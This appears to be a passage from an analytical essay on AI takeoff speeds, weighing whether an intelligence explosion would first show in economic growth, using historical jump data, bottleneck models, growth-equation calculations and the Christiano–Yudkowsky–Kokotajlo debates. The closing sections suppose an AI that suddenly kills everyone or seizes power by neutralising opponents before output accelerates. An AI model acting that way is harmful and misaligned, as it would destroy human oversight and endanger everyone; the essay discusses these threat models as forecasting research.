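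If k in AI research rose gradually towards 1, there would be a warning. The total gains from an improvement made by people would be twice the original improvement at k = 0.5, and ten times at k = 0.9. A laboratory might notice this long before it affected the economy, just as the foil detected a reaction too weak to feel as heat. But Fermi's warning also depended on adding one thin layer at a time. If a single new AI system raised k from 0.8 to 1.1, the last measurement before the explosion would show only a fivefold gain.

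### Large brains and slow culture

People had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and modern economic growth only in the last few centuries. If a brain like ours was the decisive development, its main effects took hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

The argument for a threshold starts from the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two species share most of their DNA, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky says this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added. If AI works the same way, a slightly better system could have vastly greater effects.

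However, a final change in the brain cannot by itself explain why people then lived as hunters and gatherers for well over 200,000 years. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to knowledge that they learn from one another and improve over many generations. European explorers had the same kind of brain as local people, but starved in places where the locals lived well, because the explorers did not know what to eat there or how to prepare it.

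A simple calculation, not taken from Henrich, shows how a small difference between brains could then have a large effect. Suppose that each generation discovers one new technique and passes on a fixed share, r, of everything it knows. The stock of techniques levels off at 1/(1 − r), the same formula that gave the length of a neutron chain. People who pass on 90 percent end up with 10 techniques, while people who pass on 99 percent end up with 100, even if they are no more inventive. Getting close to 100 takes a few hundred generations, so the change in the brain comes thousands of years before most of its effects. An observer would see tools improve slowly while brains stayed the same.

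Christiano's point that evolution did not select for technology fits either account. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reasoning that simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at making tools, doing science and accumulating culture. Human ancestors gained a lot once evolution began to favour such changes. AI Impacts adds that selecting for human-like success from the start could probably have produced human-like creatures that had chimpanzee-sized brains and were somewhat less capable than people.

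AI developers select only partly for usefulness. They usually begin by training a language model to predict text, and some of the model's abilities are side effects of that training. AI development therefore differs less from human evolution than Christiano's argument requires, although developers test each model for usefulness and human evolution included no such test.

The human case is also hard to apply to AI for another reason. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the idea that AI training will repeat the human leap by creating, inside an AI, a new learning process much faster than the training itself. Henrich's account gives one reason to agree. If the leap came from access to accumulated knowledge, language models have had that access since their first training run. They might still gain from keeping and sharing more of what they learn while they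 work, which would be like raising r. Progress could therefore still be fast, but a species gaining its first access to accumulated knowledge is no longer a good analogy for it.

### Ten large jumps

The human case is a single event that people can interpret in several ways. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looks for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, came early. For example, if a measure has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

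AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the trends it studied. Ten events caused jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Grace (2020) discusses their possible causes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, though some of her explanations are guesses.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of giant pyramids |
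| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | 2,085 | A new method that skipped the ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten, at the expense of accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
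| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of design, a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending, critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing for weapons | About 500 | Such a range requires great speed |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

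The transatlantic flight is a real example of the missing part. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour, which was only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. Aircraft then got faster year by year, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. Once they could, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this jump, though it would have astonished anyone who followed only the record. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way, since a missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

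The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of trend if ships would otherwise have grown linearly or exponentially. But naval ships had been growing along a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s (a finite-time singularity), and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep following the curve, and by many measures nobody built one bigger than the Great Eastern for forty years.

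Some of the jumps also had little practical value at first. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable soon failed. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) finds that first versions are almost always poor and usually improve quickly. The first nuclear weapons are his clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project had to solve many practical problems before its first test. The study also found some support for quick improvement. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump.

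These figures don't measure the chance of a jump in AI. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump, so the 32 percent that had a large and clear one is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends it examined, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. An intelligence explosion would involve feedback between many improvements, but the study measured individual trends, and none of the ten events came from a machine that improved its own design.

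Korzekwa also finds that progress in a field usually speeds up before a major advance. He isn't sure how far the pattern holds, and says it may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 1950. Even where it holds, the earlier progress may belong to a different technology. Steamships cut the time of an Atlantic crossing by three quarters over roughly the same century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the ocean. People watching the ships could see crossings getting faster, but would have learned nothing about the range of aircraft.

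## Inputs that stay slow

An AI system that could redesign its own software in an afternoon would still need chips from a factory that took years to build and would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. If AI can't grow faster than its supply of chips, energy and experimental results, the economy that provides them has to grow first. Technology's dependence on earlier technology would then limit how fast an intelligence explosion could happen, as well as the order of its steps.

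Vinding defends a version of this view by comparing two models of progress. In the single-limit model, human thinking is the main limit on technological progress, so once machines think better than people, the economy may double within months or weeks. In the many-limits model, thinking is one limit alongside energy, manufacturing, scientific instruments and much else. Machines that think better than people don't remove the other limits, so growth continues roughly as before. Vinding finds the many-limits model more plausible, though he doesn't claim that anyone holds either model in its pure form.

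His main evidence is that growth has slowed while computers have become superhuman at more and more tasks. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. If human thinking were the main limit, he argues, growth should have risen as machines took over more of the thinking. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, and in the rough historical estimates he uses, every earlier run of three doublings ended with faster growth than it began with. Some technologies are also close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are often around 90 percent efficient.

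Vinding considers each of these facts weak evidence on its own, and there are good replies to them. Much of the slowdown came from slower population growth, although growth in output per person has also slowed in rich countries. Other technologies still have plenty of room to improve. For example, a typical field turns only about 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food.

A small industry can also grow much faster than the economy that supplies it, by taking a larger share. Vinding notes that the fastest supercomputers had fallen about tenfold behind their earlier trend. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation used in notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. An industry that uses a thousandth of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold and still use only a tenth of it. Growing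 a hundredfold again would take ten times the world's electricity, so taking a larger share only postpones the limit.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a distinction close to Vinding's between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using tools. As in Henrich's account of culture, techne has improved considerably while intelligence has hardly changed. Techne also varies more from person to person, so they expect machines to take a long time to overtake it. A wider range does take longer to cross at a given speed, but its width doesn't determine how fast machines improve. An AI could also use society's existing tools, such as software and laboratories, as soon as it could operate them, which would be a kind of overhang.

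### Nine tenths of the work

If nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point about bottlenecks in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) and credits it to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and writing code and 10 waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. Even if they take no time, the project still takes 10 days. In general, if a share p of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole project goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. The maximum speedup is therefore 2 times when p is 50 percent, 10 times when it is 90 percent and 100 times when it is 99 percent.

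This helps answer Vinding's question of why machines should affect growth more by surpassing people at the remaining mental tasks than they did by surpassing them at calculation. Removing the first 45 percent of the work makes a project 1.8 times as fast, and removing the next 45 percent makes it another 5.5 times as fast. If machines have so far taken over only a modest part of the work, we should not expect to have seen much acceleration yet, even if an explosion comes later. The slowdown since the 1960s is therefore weak evidence against a later explosion.

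Even with the speedup limited to tenfold, ten years of AI research would take one year, which is fast enough to meet Chan and colleagues' description of an intelligence explosion.

### How far one input can replace another

The arithmetic assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In practice, a researcher with more time to think may need fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below one, adding more of one input soon achieves little without more of the other. Above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

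Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, applies the standard formula to AI research:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, and L is research labour from people and AI. All three equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and computing power doesn't grow, no amount of labour can raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ).

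| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

With ten times the labour, the pace is about two to three times today's in every row. It would therefore be hard to tell from measurements made early in automation which row is right, even though the limits range from 2 to infinity.

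### The scarcest task

In 2019, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the same idea to study AI as a form of automation. They found that bottlenecks might hold back growth even if AI did most of the work, but growth could become explosive if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure these bottlenecks in the American economy. They call them weak links because, when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the scarcest task limits total output no matter how much is produced of everything else. In their account, automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023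 would have been 87 percent lower.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, the model reaches a finite-time singularity around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In both cases growth accelerates for decades first. This is a reason to expect growth before an intelligence explosion, but it rests on the weak links rather than on new technology's dependence on old.

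The dates deserve little confidence. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they estimated which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they describe as "heroic". The general point is easier to accept. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Although a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, Jones remarks that we aren't 100 million times as productive.

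An explosion could still happen if weak links disappear quickly enough. In a 2026 growth model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. AI research could also have fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, since it needs no farms or building sites.

### Research that gets harder

Thorstad also points out, as Chollet and Ord do, that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He also claims that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

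A made-up example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose people would need a year to double the efficiency of AI software, and each later doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Four doublings would take them 15 years. If AI makes research ten times as fast but a bottleneck prevents any further speedup, the four doublings take a year and a half. The fifth takes another 1.6 years, and the tenth takes more than fifty. Thorstad is right that such an explosion would die out, but software would first become sixteen times as efficient, in less time than most governments take to draft a law.

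How fast ideas get harder to find also differs from field to field. For AI software, researchers measure how many times efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when this number is above one, which is the same condition as b above zero in Ord's model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of these estimates have ranges that include values below one. So ideas do get harder to find in AI, as Thorstad says, but this may or may not happen fast enough to prevent acceleration.

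### Better software on the same chips

MacAskill and Moorhouse separate three kinds of acceleration that need different inputs. The first is the software feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, which runs on existing chips. The second is a technology explosion, in which AI speeds up research in general. The third is an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories. Vinding's limits on mining, energy and manufacturing apply fully to an industrial explosion, but a software feedback loop could begin without expanding any of those three inputs.

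They give the software loop a roughly even chance of producing accelerating progress. They also think it could produce a lot of progress, because by one rough measure language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress at about 20 percent. These figures depend heavily on judgement, much of it about the two slow inputs that remain when the chips are fixed: people, and computing power for experiments.

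Tadepalli's model deals with people. AI can do some research tasks and not others, and the share it can do grows as AI improves. Suppose AI could do 90 percent of the tasks in unlimited amounts, so that people could concentrate on the rest. If the tasks can't replace one another at all, research becomes at most ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's arithmetic. But with an elasticity of 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, the limit is

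(1/0.1)^(1/(1 − 0.61)),

or about 370 times. The tenfold limit is therefore the harshest case.

Tadepalli finds that a software explosion requires two things. AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. It must also get more research out of each chip, because otherwise a fixed number of chips is spread over more and more tasks. He expresses each requirement as a rate of return that must exceed one, and estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for getting more research out of each chip. When he varies the inputs within the published ranges, both requirements hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

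The 3.45 figure assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which is a strong simplification. A short task that needs unusual judgement could remain a weak link for years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a different model and get a less favourable result. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on an index of AI ability makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, though they think it has been rising.

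### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli leaves the computing power needed for experiments out of his model, although many sceptics consider it the main obstacle. Large trials of new ideas occupy thousands of chips. Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold if computing power and labour can replace each other no better than capital and labour do in American manufacturing. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution in American manufacturing at 0.7.

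Forethought's note gives several reasons to doubt that figures from manufacturing apply. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey the note cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. That is already slightly above the table's limit for ρ = −0.4, which is supposed to hold for any number of workers.

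The formula also gives odd results when the starting point changes. Suppose a company has today's chips and one slow employee. If we set his labour to 1 and keep the weights at a half, the formula implies that no number of brilliant colleagues could make the company more than about six times as fast. Real AI companies are surely more than six times as fast as this one, so the limit can't be a fixed multiple of whatever pace we start from.

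Forethought's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means to them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest AI systems matter, and that their number doesn't rise because the largest systems use up the gains. Forethought replies that progress in algorithms did not slow over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This argument is good but not conclusive, because AI companies also hired many more researchers in those years. The extra people may have made up for the scarcer experiments, just as extra engineers kept Moore's law going.

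Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs replace each other easily.

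Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58, which means that computing power would not prevent an explosion. When they accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest systems, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case they consider a software explosion fairly implausible, because ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.

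The data don't show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing power that most of the companies used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in the model that is supposed to measure how much those experiments matter, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

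Loosemore and Goertzel argued in their 2011 essay that faster and cleverer researchers could get around slow experiments by running more of them in parallel and finding quicker ways to get the same information. Running experiments in parallel works when they are independent, but not when each one has to build on the result of the last. In AI research, it also takes more chips, which brings back the original problem.

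The guess in Forethought's note is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. The limit on the pace would then be at least about thirtyfold, and it would have little effect in the early stages. Despite the bottlenecks, the note puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. Such an explosion is defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year, without new hardware. At the recent rate of more than tenfold a year, the same increase would take nearly five years.

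### What has to wait

Limits on chips, factories and energy would delay an industrial explosion, because it consists of building more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to start relatively gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. The argument for earlier growth is strong for an industrial explosion, and most people in this dispute could accept it.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software feedback loop from two hardware loops. In one hardware loop, AI could improve chip technology, and in the other it could increase chip production. Both hardware loops require manufacturing or construction, which takes time even if AI does all the design work in a day.

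MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress in a technology explosion could be very fast overall even if medicine and particle physics stood still, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance without slow experiments. This argument treats progress as an average over fields. If people need advances in several fields at once to make something useful, the slowest field holds back progress more than the average suggests.

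They also assume that research effort depends on cognitive labour raised to the power 0.7, an exponent they take from labour's share of research spending. If physical inputs don't change, a thousand times as much cognitive labour then produces about 126 times as much research effort. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so slow inputs weaken the effect of AI labour but never cap it. As MacAskill and Moorhouse say, a fixed lag of a few years between research and results would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

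A software explosion doesn't have to wait for this construction. A shortage of experiments could limit it to a few times or a few hundred times today's pace, and it would eventually end as new ideas became harder to find, but neither limit means that the economy must grow first. Vinding's argument does apply afterwards, because an AI that became far more capable within a year would still need several more years to build its first new chip factory.

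## Whether the run-up would show in economic output

Christiano's doubling criterion offers a way to test the claim that growth comes first. He forecasts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the rate of recent decades, so the run-up would be obvious.

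When Christiano proposed the criterion in 2018, he expected faster growth to be one of many consequences of powerful AI. It was simple to state, and he thought it would be a good indicator of the others, including large military advantages. He guessed that "merely very powerful" AI might raise growth to 50 percent a year, and that incredibly powerful AI would raise it to 100 percent some years later. An early objection was that economic progress may not track technological progress, so people using the criterion could end up arguing about economics instead of what AI can do.

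### How steep the feedback can be

A calculation, not taken from Christiano, shows what the criterion requires. If M now stands for world output in the growth equation dM/dt = aM^(1+b), and b is above zero, the time left before the singularity is 1/(abM^b). Each time output doubles, the time left is divided by x = 2^b, so each doubling takes 1/x as long as the one before.

Let T be the time left, in years, when the first one-year doubling begins. A year later the time left is T/x, so T − T/x = 1, which gives T = x/(x − 1). Output was half as large when the time left was xT. Output meets the criterion if that was no more than four years earlier:

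xT − T ≤ 4.

Putting in the value of T and multiplying by x − 1 gives x² − x ≤ 4x − 4, or

(x − 1)(x − 4) ≤ 0.

Since x is above 1, it can be at most 4, so b can be at most 2.

| b | Length of the doubling just before the first one-year doubling | Growth of output in the four years before the one-year doubling begins | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 years | 4.4 times | Yes |
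| 1 | 2 years | 3 times | Yes |
| 2 | 4 years | 2 times | Just |
| 3 | 8 years | 1.65 times | No |
| 10 | 1,024 years | 1.17 times | No |

The limit is the same for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, because only the ratio of the doubling times matters. With b = 3, output fails the criterion but still grows by an average of about 13 percent a year in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. That would be the fastest growth in history, so there can be warning even when output fails the criterion. With b = 10, growth over the same four years averages about 4 percent a year, which would look like an ordinary boom.

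The calculation also assumes that a and b stay constant. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year until a new AI system changed the equation overnight, there would be no four-year doubling first, whatever b had been until then. So Christiano's forecast requires moderate feedback and an equation that doesn't change too suddenly. Economic history offers some evidence on both.

### Twelve thousand years of output

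AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the criterion to estimates of past gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The researchers looked for cases where output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many years before that.

They found two apparent cases in which output doubled before it had ever doubled within four times as long, both before 3000 BC. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Agriculture began in that period, around 9000 BC. The industrial revolution doesn't qualify, because growth had sped up gradually enough beforehand. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 nearly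 qualifies. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years before 1200.

So one of the two great accelerations in economic history met the criterion, and the other apparently didn't. The second result is less certain because early records are sparse. To rule out a doubling before 10,000 BC, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from a period in which output took 15,000 years to grow by a third of the amount needed to double.

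In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the growth equation and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is close to the 0.5 that Bellina and colleagues found and far below 2. If that value held, the first four-year doubling would begin about nine years before the first one-year doubling.

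In Roodman's model, the median date for the singularity, when output becomes infinite, is 2047. He doesn't believe this will happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output could greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

Growth has already fallen behind Roodman's curve. Without random shocks, a singularity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, according to the time-left formula. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of only 3.7 percent a year. Roodman accepts that steady modern growth is hard to reconcile with the curve. American output per person, for example, has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. But he argues that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady, whereas accelerating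 growth follows easily from standard assumptions.

### Doubts about the old figures

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the early data are too poor to support any particular curve. Most historical population figures are guesses, and output figures for early periods depend on them. He notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

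When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to world population up to 1700, he got a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the population could have grown exponentially, without its growth rate rising. He doesn't much trust this result either, because it comes from the same data.

Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that growth changed in a few large steps. Nomadic foragers couldn't accumulate capital, such as draught animals, as farmers could. Farming societies lacked fossil fuels, organised research and many modern institutions. The surge in growth after 1500 may also be due in large part to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

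Christiano replied in the discussion below the essay that the data are good enough to show some acceleration. If output grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase between 10,000 BC and the year 0. Nobody thinks the old figures are wrong by enough to allow that. But he noted that the calculation is sensitive to the later figures. If output only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the implied increase for the earlier period is a hundredfold, which is much easier to believe.

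Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b is 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. But he conceded that growth may accelerate in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was surprisingly high, at a level that had about a one in ten chance under the model.

None of these estimates is close to 2, so the long record doesn't support feedback as steep as the criterion rules out. A change in the equation itself is harder to dismiss, because if growth rates really did change in a few large steps, we can infer little from the value of b between steps about how fast the next step will be.

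### How farming and industry took over

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, developed the idea of large steps mathematically. He treats the economy since two million BC as a series of growth modes, each of which grows at its own constant rate. If x and y are the outputs of an old mode and a new one, their combined output is

(x^c + y^c)^(1/c).

The number c determines how sharp the transition is. When c is 1, the two outputs simply add up. The larger c is, the more abruptly the faster mode takes over, and as c gets close to zero the transition becomes very slow. Hanson estimated the following values:

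| Mode | Doubling time | Number of doublings | c for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | At least 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting abruptly, while industry took over from farming gradually, as AI Impacts also found. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farming technology.

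In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson points out that each transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took over within a few millennia, though the hunting economy had been doubling about every 250,000 years. Industry took over within a few centuries, though the farming economy had been doubling every 900 years.

He estimates that the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. If the next transition were as gradual, relative to this doubling time, as the industrial revolution was, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold. A transition like the one to farming would be faster still. Even the slower, industrial precedent would therefore be close to borderline under the doubling criterion, because output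 would have to double in little more than those three years.

Hanson explains how this could happen by picturing tasks as a landscape with a rising sea. The tasks that machines do best are under water, and the shore moves inland as machines get cheaper or better. Past progress has flooded the land gradually. But if many human jobs require similar abilities, they form a wide plateau just above the water, and a small rise could flood all of it. He expected this from emulations of human brains, which would match people at most tasks at about the same time. Language models' abilities are so uneven that their landscape may have no single plateau.

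These estimates are based on only three modes and two transitions, and they also depend on the formula. If the outputs of four modes are simply added together, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The version in the table, which Hanson preferred, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In the preferred version, the economy's doubling time also falls from 15 years towards 6.3 years, with the industrial mode becoming dominant in 2020. However, output since 2000 has taken longer than 15 years to double, which counts against that version.

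Hanson observes that a new, faster mode of economic growth can develop inside the old economy for a long time before it affects total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Someone who counted journals could have discovered the pace of the industrial economy long before the whole economy reached it. But many small sectors grow fast, and Hanson notes that nearly all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. So although a new era would start as a fast-growing sector, the existence of such a sector is only weak evidence that a new era is beginning.

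### Catastrophe before growth

Yudkowsky doesn't expect any warning in economic output. In his exchange with Christiano, he says he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He objects to Christiano's description of the sceptics' view, in which growth rises from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. In Yudkowsky's scenario, growth never reaches 3,000 percent either, unless an AI consuming the solar system counts as economic output.

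He argues that many forces keep world output on trend, most of which have nothing to do with technology. Governments could already double output, in his view, by opening their borders and allowing more housing. They don't, and he expects that they would also forbid AI systems to build houses. During the Covid pandemic, they kept their slow approval procedures and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. An AI that could make its own molecular factories wouldn't need anyone's permission, so it could depart from the trend without first raising output.

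He also thinks Christiano's view requires an unlikely kind of AI, one general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to improve itself dangerously. People would have to adopt it almost everywhere, and no laboratory could build anything much better during the four years that the doubling takes.

Christiano answers that AI will become easier to deploy as it improves. Today's systems spread slowly and extremely powerful ones would spread fast, so those in between should spread at an intermediate speed. This answers the point about adoption better than the point about rival laboratories. It also relies on his argument that weaker AI will already be very useful.

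The postwar record gives Yudkowsky some support. Hanson observes in IEEE Spectrum that growth was relatively steady from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change, and no single technology had much effect on it. If computers and jet aircraft couldn't change the trend in output, a laboratory could probably make a lot of progress without changing it either. But none of those technologies could replace most human labour, as the AI in Christiano's forecast could.

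### When it is too late to act

Daniel Kokotajlo makes a different objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is mainly concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could happen when an AI takes over, or years earlier, when developers deploy a system they can no longer correct.

Kokotajlo argues that better AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, each after its own delay. Spreading a technology through the world economy takes years. An AI could take power more quickly, because it would only have to neutralise its opponents. There is no reason for the two delays to match, so the point of no return could come before output accelerates, at about the same time or well after. Kokotajlo says his arguments aren't conclusive, but he thinks it reasonably likely that the point of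 no return would come first.

His historical example is the European conquests. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear that they would shape the rest of the world. But world output still seemed to be on its old trend and didn't grow much faster until about 1850.

A reply under the essay translates this history into modern doubling times. American output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. After the second doubling, but not before, an observer might suspect that the economy was moving to a new growth mode. Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 because it was the first date at which growth looked unusual, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

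Both may be right. A doubling in seven years means growth of about 10 percent a year, which economists would now notice long before the doubling was complete. So the example shows that one group can gain a decisive lead before anyone recognises a new era, but it is weaker evidence that this can happen without any effect on output. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products might have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then use a system widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind. His position becomes stronger the sooner extremely capable AI arrives, because weaker systems then have less time to spread.

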